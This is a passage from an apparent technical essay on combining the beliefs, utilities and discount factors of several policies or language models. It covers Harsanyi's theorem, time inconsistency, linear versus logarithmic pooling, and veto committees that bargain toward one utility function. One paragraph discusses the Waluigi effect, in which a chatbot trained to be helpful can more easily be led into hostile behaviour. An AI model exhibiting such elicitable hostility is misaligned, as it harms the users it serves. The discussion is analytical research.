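Unequal weights can make the group favor this particular bet. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and member 1's beliefs, the group values it at 0.16. But if each member instead wins 1 when right and loses 8 when wrong, both still want to bet, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. Their utilities add up to −7 whether or not s happens, and the weighted sum is negative in both cases as long as each member has more than a ninth of the total weight.

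Several theorems show that the problem is general. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that no method of combining beliefs and utilities separately can always respect unanimous preferences, unless one member's beliefs always become the group's. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that if two Bayesian decision-makers differ in both beliefs and utilities, an expected-utility maximiser can respect all their shared preferences only by copying one of them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that a compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions, even if the utility of a prize can depend on which event happens. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, credit Philippe Mongin with the corresponding result for larger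 groups, published in 1995.

This problem arises only when the members differ in both beliefs and utilities. If policies learned from different data but have the same utility function, the group can adopt that function and average their probabilities. An option with a higher expected utility for every policy then has a higher expected utility for the group. If the policies have different rewards but share one model of the world, Harsanyi's theorem applies again.

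When an agent adds up Q-values from several modules, the modules may differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. A Q-value depends on predictions as well as rewards, so if the modules have different rewards and different data, the agent may be adding numbers based on incompatible predictions. The sum still gives every action a score and respects unanimous preferences. It also favours both bets, including the one on which the members are certain to lose 7 between them. Each module gets more weight in the situations to which it assigns a higher probability. If s happens, member 1's utility has a weight of 0.9 and member 2's has a weight of 0.1. So if the agent observes s and then adds the modules' utilities with equal weights, it will prefer to cancel the bet it has just accepted.

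### Should such agreement bind the group?

The members want the bet for opposite reasons. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because differences in belief and differences in utility cancel out and leave the same preference. A defender of the Pareto condition can reply that each member expects to be worse off if the group refuses the bet, and might try to place it elsewhere. This is a practical reason to accept the bet when members can act independently, but it doesn't make the bet a good one.

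Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. The argument is even stronger for learned policies, because correcting a policy's forecast doesn't wrong it, and a developer can often check which forecast is better. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) suggests calculating every member's expected utility with one set of probabilities, such as those of the system that combines them. This restores Harsanyi's theorem, but the group then follows the preferences its members would have if they shared those probabilities, rather than their actual preferences.

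A milder remedy lets the members keep their own beliefs. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that unanimous preferences should bind the group only when the members agree on the probabilities of all relevant events. The group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs. The group can then refuse the bet on s, because the members disagree about how likely s is.

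Even this condition can lead to the wrong choice. Pivato and Tchouante describe two people, Ann and Bob, who initially assign probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 to three states, r, s and t. Option α pays each of them 100 in r or t, and option β pays each of them 100 in s. Ann then learns that t is false, and Bob learns that r is false. Each now gives s a probability of about 0.04 and expects about 96 from α and 4 from β. They agree on the probability of winning with each option, so the restricted condition requires the group to choose α. But their combined information rules out both r and t, so β is certain to win.

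Ann and Bob could be two policies that learned from different parts of a dataset. Getting the right answer requires combining their evidence instead of averaging their conclusions. A developer who finds that every member prefers some action should also check what each member expects to happen, and why. This is easy if the policies score outcomes that a separate model predicts. It is much harder if each policy is a single network that outputs only an action, because it may not be clear from its choices whether its beliefs or its goals are unusual.

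### Members with different patience

Members who agree about all probabilities may still discount the future differently. A group that averages their utilities can then reverse its choices, as an earlier example showed with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The group prefers 10 points now to 14 points one step later, which it values at 9.8. If both rewards are delayed by another step, it prefers the 14 points, which it values at 7.42, to the 10 points, which it values at 7.

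The choice reverses because the impatient member gives little weight to distant rewards. The group discounts the first step of delay by a factor of 0.7, the second by about 0.76 and the third by about 0.81. The factor keeps rising towards 0.9, since only the patient member has much at stake in the distant future. Economists call this pattern present bias. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2012), a presentation of work in progress, Jackson and Yariv calculated that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight on the reward in period t is 1/t, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting.

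Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove that if the members differ in patience, any method of combining their utilities, not just a weighted sum, must be time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. An earlier result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans implies that time consistency, as Jackson and Yariv define it, requires the group to have a single constant discount factor. If that factor isn't one of the members' own, the group will sometimes go against a preference that all the members share.

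If a group compromises on a discount factor of 0.7 when its members have factors of 0.9 and 0.5, it can reject an option that both members prefer. Suppose a steady stream gives 14 points on each of three days, and an uneven one gives 18.7 points on the first day, none on the second and 24 on the third. The patient member values the steady stream at 37.94 and the uneven one at 38.14. The impatient member values them at 24.5 and 24.7. Both members prefer the uneven stream, but the group prefers the steady one, because it values them at 30.66 for the steady stream and 30.46 for the uneven one.

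Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that majority preferences over reward streams form cycles whenever no majority of members has the same discount factor. For example, three members with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 might vote on the streams (1, 1, 1), (1.1, 0.4, 1.6) and (1.2, 0.4, 1.3). The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each by two votes to one.

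People who choose for others have the same difficulty. In laboratory experiments by Jackson and Yariv, three quarters of those who made decisions for a group were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

### Consistent over time, or the same at all times?

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition combines two requirements. Time consistency, in their narrower sense, means that a plan the group prefers today is still the one it prefers tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date. A single member with a constant discount factor has both properties. A group that adds the utilities of members with different discount factors can have either property, but not both.

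To be time-consistent, the group must give member i the weight

wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)βᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)βⱼᵗ

at time t, where βᵢ is the member's discount factor. These are the shifting weights that let the group of an impatient and a patient policy keep to its plan in an earlier section. To be time-invariant, it must keep the weights fixed.

Millner and Heal compare two kinds of planner with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner splits the money equally between them, and ten years later Ada has spent her share much faster than her sister. A time-consistent planner has no reason to step in, but a planner who weights the twins equally again at 70 will want to give Ada some of Bertha's remaining money. A developer who regularly evens out the unspent credits of several agents does the same thing, and a patient agent that expects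 this has less reason to save.

### Rewards that depend on history

Pitis brings the problem into reinforcement learning, where designers usually assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Its play objective gives 0.5 for each step of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. Its work objective gives 0.3 for each step of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The plans have these values at the start:

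| Plan | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play once and then work. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never works, which is the worst plan in the table.

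Pitis proves that no Markovian way of combining such objectives avoids the problem in general. Suppose the combined agent maximises expected utility, never changes its plans merely because time has passed, is indifferent between options that have equal value under every objective, and gives each objective nonzero weight. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the agent's value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values both before and after each step. Comparing the two sums gives w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the objectives' discount factors and γ is the agent's. Both equations can hold only if γ₁ = γ₂.

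The agent can avoid this problem by changing the weights over time, as in Millner and Heal's formula. After one step, it multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Always working is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. Its combined reward is no longer Markovian, because the value of playing depends on what came before. But the agent only has to remember one extra number per objective, not its whole history. In this example it could just track the time step, because the discount factors never change. If they depend on what the agent does, the extra numbers have to record that too.

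This solution gives the agent's first step control over all later ones, which is a disadvantage if its objectives are supposed to change. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent mixes some of its current weights into the inherited ones at every step. In one test, the agent gradually came to value occasional play. With 90% of the weight on the inherited values, it played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. Judged by its original preferences, this plan was worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200.

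Jackson and Yariv had already concluded in *Collective Time Preferences*, an early abstract of their work, that a decision-maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent. The same applies to an agent whose sub-policies have different discount factors. Engineers usually set these factors themselves, so the simplest solution is to use the same one for every sub-policy, and ordinary addition then works. This isn't always practical, since a robot's collision-avoidance module may only need to look a few steps ahead, while its navigation module plans a whole route. If an arbitrator adds their Q-values afresh at every step, the robot may put off a detour just as Pitis's agent puts off work.

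Pitis extends the argument to policies that sample their actions, such as language models, by treating the logarithm of an action's probability as its utility. He offers this for practical use and doesn't claim that such policies are ideally rational. A language model can read the earlier conversation, so it could in principle adjust the weights it gives to members' utilities as it goes, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will. To check whether it does, a developer can ask an agent to plan a long task, then offer it the original choices again partway through without giving it new information.

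## What does averaging the outputs of several models do to their preferences?

Developers who run several language models together usually average their outputs, because each model gives a probability for every possible next token even if nobody has written down a utility function for it. They can average the probabilities or the raw scores used to compute them, and this choice affects whether the ensemble has a stable utility function.

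### Averaging probabilities or averaging scores

Averaging the probabilities gives the linear pool from the first section, P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o), with positive weights βᵢ that add up to one. Engineers call a model's raw scores logits. The model converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Averaging the logits gives the logarithmic pool,

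P(o) = Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why, take log-probability as utility again, so that Uᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o). This is the member's logit minus a constant that is the same for every outcome. The weighted sum of these utilities is U(o) = Σ βᵢ log Pᵢ(o), and its softmax is

e^U(o) / Σ e^U(o′) = Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ / Σ Π Pᵢ(o′)^βᵢ,

where the sums run over all outcomes o′. This is the logarithmic pool, and the constants have cancelled. So an ensemble that averages logits adds up utilities in the way Harsanyi's theorem requires, as long as log-probabilities really are the members' utilities.

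The two pools give very different results when one model assigns an outcome a probability near zero. Suppose two equally weighted models give a risky command probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001. The linear pool gives it 0.45, but the logarithmic pool gives it only about 0.03. Lee and colleagues explain the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) log(P(o)/Q(o)), which is large if P often produces outcomes that are very unlikely under Q. The logarithmic pool minimises the weighted average of KL(P‖Pᵢ), so it gives little probability to any outcome that is very unlikely under at least one model. The linear pool minimises the weighted average of KL(Pᵢ‖P), so it gives substantial probability to any outcome that is likely under at least one model.

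A near-veto is useful if it comes from a safety filter, but a faulty model can block a correct answer in the same way. The logarithmic pool also gives confident members more influence. If a developer halves a model's temperature, a setting that divides all its logits, the gaps between its log-probabilities double, as if its weight had doubled. An overconfident model therefore has the same advantage as the bunny's food module did when its rewards were ten times too large. In a linear pool, by contrast, a member with a weight of 0.1 cannot change any outcome's probability by more than 0.1.

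### Removing an option

If an ensemble has a single utility function, removing one option shouldn't change how it ranks the others. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, discuss a standard version of this requirement for choosers that act at random. A chooser follows the Luce rule if each option has a fixed positive weight w and is chosen from any menu with probability equal to w divided by the total weight of the options on that menu. The ratio of option A's probability to option B's is then the same whatever else is available.

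Suppose two models choose among replies A, B and C, and the developer then blocks C. Each model follows the Luce rule, so it rescales its probabilities for A and B to add up to one.

| | A | B | C | A, with C blocked | B, with C blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Linear pool | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
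| Logarithmic pool | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The linear pool favours B over A when C is available and A over B when it isn't. Model 1 strongly prefers A to B, but it gives A and B together only a fifth of its probability, so this preference has little effect on the pool until C is removed. The logarithmic pool favours A by about 2.1 to 1 in both cases. In general, a logarithmic pool of members that follow the Luce rule also follows it, with each option's number equal to the weighted product of the members' numbers.

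This can matter when a program blocks certain tokens. If the program averages the probabilities and then blocks C, B stays ahead of A, but if it blocks C in each model before averaging, A moves ahead. With averaged logits, the order of these two steps makes no difference. This assumes that each model keeps its ratios fixed. Stating in a model's prompt that C is unavailable may also change its ratio of A to B, and then neither averaging method is guaranteed to be consistent.

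### When does every member gain?

Lee and colleagues ask whether the members of a pool are better off in it than on their own. They define a member's welfare gap as

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is the member's average utility when the pool produces the outcome, and the second is its average utility when it produces the outcome alone. The member gains from pooling if the first term is larger.

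Suppose two equally weighted models have the distributions (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) over replies A, B and C, and each model's utility for a reply is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to that reply. Their logarithmic pool is (0.9375, 0.03125, 0.03125), which raises each model's average utility from about −0.358 to −0.318. For the first model, the gain from replacing some B replies with A exceeds the loss from replacing others with C. The linear pool is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which lowers each model's average utility to −0.445.

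If the distributions are instead (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.05, 0.45), the logarithmic pool is (0.625, 0.1875, 0.1875), and both models lose, going from about −0.856 to −1.145. No other weights let both gain, because a model with half the weight or less always loses. In both examples, each model splits the probability of B and C nine to one, and the two models disagree about which is likelier. The examples differ in the probability the models give A. With the same nine-to-one split, both models gain if they give A a probability of 0.8, and both lose if they give it 0.75.

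An equivalent formula for the gap shows why:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool is less spread out than the member's own distribution, by enough to make up for their disagreement. The logarithmic pool can achieve this by nearly eliminating the replies that only one model finds plausible.

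Lee and colleagues prove several general results:

- With two outcomes, no logarithmic pool of members with different distributions can benefit some without harming others. The pool's probability for A lies between the members' probabilities. If two members give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the equal-weight pool gives it about 0.79. The second member gains, because the pool produces its favourite more often than it would itself, and the first loses. If the members have different favourites, both lose.
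- A linear pool can't do it with any number of outcomes. The average of several different distributions is more spread out than they are on average, so the weighted average of the members' gaps is always negative.
- With three or more outcomes, some logarithmic pools benefit every member, for any number of members and any positive weights. In the proof, all the members are almost certain of the same outcome, as in the first example.
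- Some sets of members can't all gain under any weights. Suppose three members each give 0.9 to a different outcome and 0.05 to each of the others. A member gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 0.9, and at most one outcome can have that much.
- Members that differ only slightly from their pool can't all gain either, apart from a possible special case. If some are a little more spread out than the pool, others must be a little less so.

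The last result suggests that an ensemble of lightly fine-tuned copies of one model will rarely benefit all its members in this sense, but that is no reason to expect the ensemble to behave badly.

### Does probability stand for preference?

These results depend on treating a model's log-probabilities as its utilities. Lee and colleagues argue that this fits language model training, which maximises the log-probability of the training text. They also draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and acts to bring them about.

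The argument from training seems weak to me. During training, the text is fixed and the model's probabilities change to fit it. The welfare gap instead holds the model's probabilities fixed and changes the source of the text. A model that gives a high probability to rain tomorrow has learned something about the weather, but this training doesn't reward it for making rain more likely. The assumption is more reasonable when the outcomes are the model's own actions, because the probabilities then describe what it does.

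Even for actions, using log-probability as the measure of utility has odd consequences. If a model's distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), halving its temperature changes it to about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The model's average utility by its original measure rises from about −0.90 to −0.69, though its ranking of the outcomes is the same. The average would be highest if the model always produced its most probable outcome, so if log-probability were really its utility, we would have to explain why it samples other outcomes at all. One could answer that sampling is a kind of error, as in the common model of noisy choice, but then lowering the temperature would always count as making the model better off.

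Gains from pooling can also depend on wording. In the first example, suppose B and C are the same answer in different words. Both models then give 0.9 to A and 0.1 to the other answer, so they agree and neither can gain from pooling. But if the program treats the two wordings as separate outcomes, the logarithmic pool raises A to 0.9375 and both models appear to gain. The linear pool gives A 0.9 in either case.

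If the members' wishes are separate from their predictions, the conclusion about who can gain may be reversed. Suppose again that three members each give 0.9 to a different outcome, but each cares only about getting the outcome the next member considers most likely. An equal-weight logarithmic pool gives every outcome a probability of one third, so each member's chance of getting what it wants rises from 0.05 to one third. Lee and colleagues use a similar example to show that everyone can gain under other utilities. The members gain only if the pool determines what happens, since adopting it merely as a forecast doesn't change the outcome.

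Log-probabilities have a clearer meaning when developers train models with a reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. If P₀ is the original model, r the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

P(o) ∝ P₀(o)·e^(r(o)/λ).

The log-probability is then the reward divided by λ, plus the original model's log-probability and a constant. If several models start from the same original model and use the same λ, their logarithmic pool is exactly the policy that ideal training on the weighted average of their rewards would produce. In this case, we can learn something from the pool's utility function about what the developer trained the models to achieve. But real training only approximates this ideal, and to recover the reward we first have to subtract the original model's log-probabilities.

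### Mutual gain is not coherence

An ensemble can be coherent even if every member loses from joining it. In the second example, both models lose, but their logarithmic pool still has a utility function, Σ βᵢ log Pᵢ, which ranks A first, with B and C tied. Every logarithmic pool has such a function by construction. Mutual gain is more relevant to whether the members would join if they had a choice.

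Whether every member gains also depends on how we count the members. We can describe the first of the two models that gained, with its distribution of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), as a logarithmic pool of two sub-policies, each with half of the model's weight. Their distributions are about (0.909, 0.091, 0.0001) and (0.452, 0.045, 0.503). The ensemble's output doesn't change, but both sub-policies lose, one falling from about −0.306 to −0.452 and the other from −0.845 to −0.862. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where everyone gains, we can split a member so that one of its parts loses while the pool stays the same. An observer who sees only the ensemble's output can't tell which description is right.

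They show that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different members, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the parts of a single network. They still try to do this for the Waluigi effect, in which training a chatbot to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile behaviour out of it. They treat the chatbot as a logarithmic pool of personas and suppose that training gives the helpful persona more weight but hardly changes the overall output. To cancel the extra helpfulness, either a persona that leans the same way must lose weight or an opposed one must gain weight.

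The mathematics is sound, but the result comes mostly from assuming that the output barely changes. A chatbot that becomes noticeably more helpful violates that assumption. Lee and colleagues also say their components need not correspond to any identifiable persona or circuit in a trained model.

### One model in place of many

A developer may want to replace an expensive ensemble with one model that gives the same average responses. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) gives the exact condition for this. Under each setting, a model has a list of response probabilities for a whole set of questions. A single model can reproduce every weighted average of the lists it produces under different settings if and only if the collection of those lists is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

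For example, if a model can only answer "yes" or "no" with certainty, no setting reproduces an ensemble that is split evenly. If we can steer its probability of "yes" to any value, some setting will. Matching the ensemble on many questions is harder, because one setting has to match all the answers at once. Wang and colleagues expect convexity to hold more often for language models than for people, because prompts and fine-tuning can shift a model's output probabilities. This seems plausible for a few simple questions, but they don't test it directly.

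Their own method keeps the ensemble. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer surveys as up to 300 invented people, then weighted those people so that their combined answers would match those of real populations. On an American survey about trust in science, the mean squared error on new questions was 0.0087 with fitted weights and 0.0332 with equal weights.

A single model that matches an ensemble's average responses may still have no preference ordering. The three coding policies whose majority votes formed a cycle rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. On average, they choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A model that we can steer freely on each question can reproduce these averages, but its most likely answers form the same cycle. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' theory, which doesn't assume that choices are consistent.

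Averaging logits avoids this cycle if the members' answers come from utilities. Suppose each member gives its first choice a utility of 2, its second 1 and its third 0, and its log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in utility. The members' log-odds for A over B are then 1, −2 and 1, which average to zero, as do those for the other two pairs. The logarithmic pool is therefore indifferent between all three options. Unequal weights would usually produce a strict ranking and could never produce a cycle.

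### Weights that work for every subgroup

So far the members and their weights have been fixed, but in practice developers add and remove models. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi ask what makes an aggregation rule consistent across all possible groups of models. They require that when two separate groups merge, the merged group's output is a weighted average of the two groups' outputs, with positive weight on each. The weights may at first depend on which groups are merging.

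They prove that each member must then have a single fixed weight w, which is the same in every group it joins, and that the output of any group G is

f(G) = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where fᵢ is member i's own output and the sums run over the members of G. The linear pool has this form if the outputs are probabilities. The logarithmic pool has it if the outputs are logits, provided all members measure them from the same zero, for example by giving one particular outcome a logit of zero.

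The theorem requires that the outputs don't all lie on one line. Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 give "yes" probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. A rule could assign 1/4 to models 1 and 2 together, 3/4 to models 2 and 3, 3/8 to models 1 and 3, and 7/16 to all three. Whenever two groups merge, the result lies between their values, as required. But no fixed set of weights fits these results, because the first two pairs imply that all three models have equal weights, while the third implies that model 1 outweighs model 3 by five to three. A probability for a yes-or-no question is a single number, so the outputs always lie on a line. The theorem therefore never applies to such questions, but it usually applies when there are three or more outcomes.

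If one group's output may completely replace the other's, the members can also have ranks, and the rule then averages only the highest-ranked members present. The proof requires a slightly stronger condition on the outputs. For example, a system follows such a rule if it uses its best model when that model is available and otherwise averages two smaller ones. Ranks make the system's behaviour change abruptly when a model enters or leaves. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show that ranks are impossible if the members can vary continuously and small changes to a member must have only small effects.

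The same theorem applies to preferences over lotteries. Suppose every member prefers one particular lottery to another, and we scale all utilities so that the gap between those two is 1. The merging requirement is then equivalent to a Pareto condition for groups, under which the merged group prefers x to y whenever one group prefers x and the other prefers x or is indifferent. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi describe the result as an extension of Harsanyi's theorem, which covers one fixed group. Here, each member must also keep the same weight in every subgroup.

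This condition is demanding, because a developer who retunes the weights after adding a model will usually change the relative weights of the old ones. Sometimes those weights should change. If a developer adds an exact copy of a model under a new name, fixed weights give that model extra influence. The developer can prevent this by splitting the original weight between the two copies, as Lee and colleagues do when they split a member. But the original's weight then depends on whether its copy is present, which Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's rules don't allow. For an ensemble of models with similar training data, and so similar mistakes, I would rather adjust the weights and accept that two subgroups may sometimes agree on a choice that the whole ensemble rejects.

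## Would the members strike bargains that leave them with one utility function?

Voting, summing and pooling can all produce a result that some member dislikes. Under a veto rule, the group keeps its current option unless every member accepts a change. Such a group has incomplete preferences, and AI alignment researchers disagree about whether its members would bargain until it had a complete preference ordering.

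### Groups in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents* (2019) describes a committee that shares one pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Each accepts any change that doesn't make the pizza worse by their own standard. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't trade one topping for the other.

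Nobody can exploit this committee with a money pump, a series of trades that brings a chooser back to where it started minus a fee. The committee accepts only trades that leave every member at least as well off, so no series of trades can make a member worse off. The coding policies that voted by majority had no such rule, and they paid three credits to return to their original plan. The committee still has no utility function over pizzas, because it refuses to swap one topping for the other even when the swap comes with a small bonus.

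Wentworth also argues the converse, that any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options match those of some veto committee. Each member ranks the options along one axis, and B is at least as high as A on every axis exactly when the system would trade A for B. The smallest number of axes that works is the order dimension of the preferences. It is two for the pizza committee and one for a complete ordering. We can't infer from the order dimension how many members a system really has, because a single policy biased toward keeping its current topping could behave exactly like the committee.

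A veto committee can also describe an agent whose preferences depend on its past. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as different options. The traveller can't move between them and so has no preference between them. In a market, the distribution of wealth corresponds to the traveller's past.

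The veto rule works only when there is a current option to keep. If the committee has no pizza yet and must pick pepperoni or mushrooms, the rule doesn't determine which. A robot can stay on its present course when its controllers disagree, but a chatbot that has to write a reply has no obvious default unless its designer supplies one, such as declining to answer.

### Gains that the vetoes block

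In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Nate Soares objected to Wentworth's view on the grounds that a group nobody can exploit may still pass up guaranteed gains. Suppose a market offers two traders, Alice and Bob, a pair of deals. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first deal and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would end up one pepper ahead.

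Soares expects capable members to find such gains. They don't need side payments if they can agree in advance. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the other way round. Each would veto the result in which they lose $1, but both do far better on average if they promise beforehand to accept either result.

Soares convinced Wentworth, who worked out the argument with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

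| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza, and from time to time somebody offers to replace their current pizza with one with a random topping. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair therefore has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would also have equal utility, but John and David both prefer pepperoni.

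Before the offers begin, the two can sign a contract in which John promises to allow mushroom to be traded for anchovy, and David promises to allow anchovy to be traded for pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ordering, from most to least preferred: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each promise takes effect. Suppose they get three offers, each equally likely to be any topping except cheese, which makes 64 possible sequences. The contract changes the final pizza from mushroom to anchovy in 3 sequences and from anchovy to pepperoni in 5, so anchovy, David's favourite after sausage, becomes rarer. With the utilities above he still gains a little, but he would lose if he valued anchovy at more than 3.5.

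Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. At the signing, a random draw decides which promises take effect. In the three-offer case, John's promise can always hold and David's can hold with a probability of two thirds:

| Chances in 64 of ending with | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes only | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
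| Plain contract | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.25 |
| Randomised contract | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

Anchovy is now as likely as it was without a contract, and the only change is that a probability of 3/64 has moved from mushroom to pepperoni. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, whatever utilities they assign to the toppings. The same adjustment works for other sequences of offers. John's promise makes anchovy more likely and David's makes it less likely, each in proportion to the promise's probability, so some pair of probabilities for the two promises leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

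### Why a utility function would be stable

Wentworth and Lorell call a group's preferences strongly incomplete if the group prefers some option B to A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. The preferences over pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are strongly incomplete. When a group has such preferences, a randomised contract can move some probability from A to B, so the members have a reason to sign one.

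If the group's preferences are never strongly incomplete, a utility function can describe them. Suppose the group has no preference between X and Y but prefers Z to X. It must then have a preference between Z and Y, or its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer Y to Z, because it would then also prefer Y to X. So it prefers Z to Y. The same reasoning works when Z is worse than X. X and Y therefore compare in the same way with everything else, and the utility function can assign them the same number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members who can sign any contract will stop signing them only when a utility function fits their joint preferences, unless the bargaining breaks down.

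This treats a remaining gap as a tie, which is generous. In the randomised contract, David's promise fails to take effect one time in three, and the pair then won't trade anchovy and pepperoni in either direction. With only five pizzas, the two can be assigned the same utility. But if the menu gains a pepperoni pizza with olives, which both members like slightly better than plain pepperoni, David still won't give up anchovy for it. The pair's preferences are then strongly incomplete again, so they need another contract. With a long and varied menu, the members would have to settle nearly every comparison.

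The argument also doesn't determine which ordering they will end up with. John would rather sign the plain contract and David the randomised one. Soares points out that the members can't settle such a dispute from their utility functions alone, because anyone can rescale them, so they also need some view of what is fair. The pizza argument doesn't establish that the resulting group will treat risk consistently. If the group does, Harsanyi's theorem implies that its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the bargain in effect sets the weights.

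The terms also depend on the offers they expect. With two offers instead of three, the plain contract already leaves anchovy as common as before. With four, David's promise should take effect only 52% of the time. John's and David's tastes are the same in all three cases, so a change in environment alone may give them a reason to renegotiate.

### Obstacles to signing and keeping the contract

Wentworth and Lorell discuss several weaknesses in their own argument. One is that John and David consider only the next pizza when they use their vetoes, but the whole series of offers when they sign. This combination makes most sense if a far-sighted designer or training process sets the preferences of short-sighted members.

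Members who look ahead while trading also care about what a pizza can be traded for later. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth taking even for a member who dislikes it. Its trade value falls as time runs out, or if the members learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. The contract therefore has to be a policy for every situation, because a fixed ranking of toppings can't reflect these changes. If the members expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that suit both, although they could also bet on the disagreement.

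There is no gain if a necessary trade is never offered. John's promise is useless to him if nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy. Irreversible choices can have this effect because an option the group can never leave can't be a step towards something better. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* pointed this out with an example about life and death. In such cases, Wentworth and Lorell's argument shows only that the group would not mind completing its preferences, since the added preference would never affect a trade.

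Another commenter doubted that contracts are easy enough to make. Even if they take no effort, private information can prevent a deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, in general no voluntary procedure without outside money guarantees every trade that would benefit both. David, for example, has a reason to exaggerate how much he likes anchovy. This obstacle is smaller for policies whose utilities a developer can inspect.

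The members also have to keep their promises. Suppose John has let the mushroom pizza be traded for anchovy, and someone now offers pepperoni. David has the pizza he wanted, so he would do better to veto the trade he promised to allow. If John foresees this, he won't sign the contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) analyses a game with this structure, in which one player accepts or rejects a contract and the other then complies or exploits the first. Complying can be rational if the players deal with each other repeatedly. It can also be rational through what philosophers call resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan even when a later step looks unattractive by itself. If a player is known to be resolute, the other will accept the contract, and the resolute player does better than with no deal.

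### Thornley's reply

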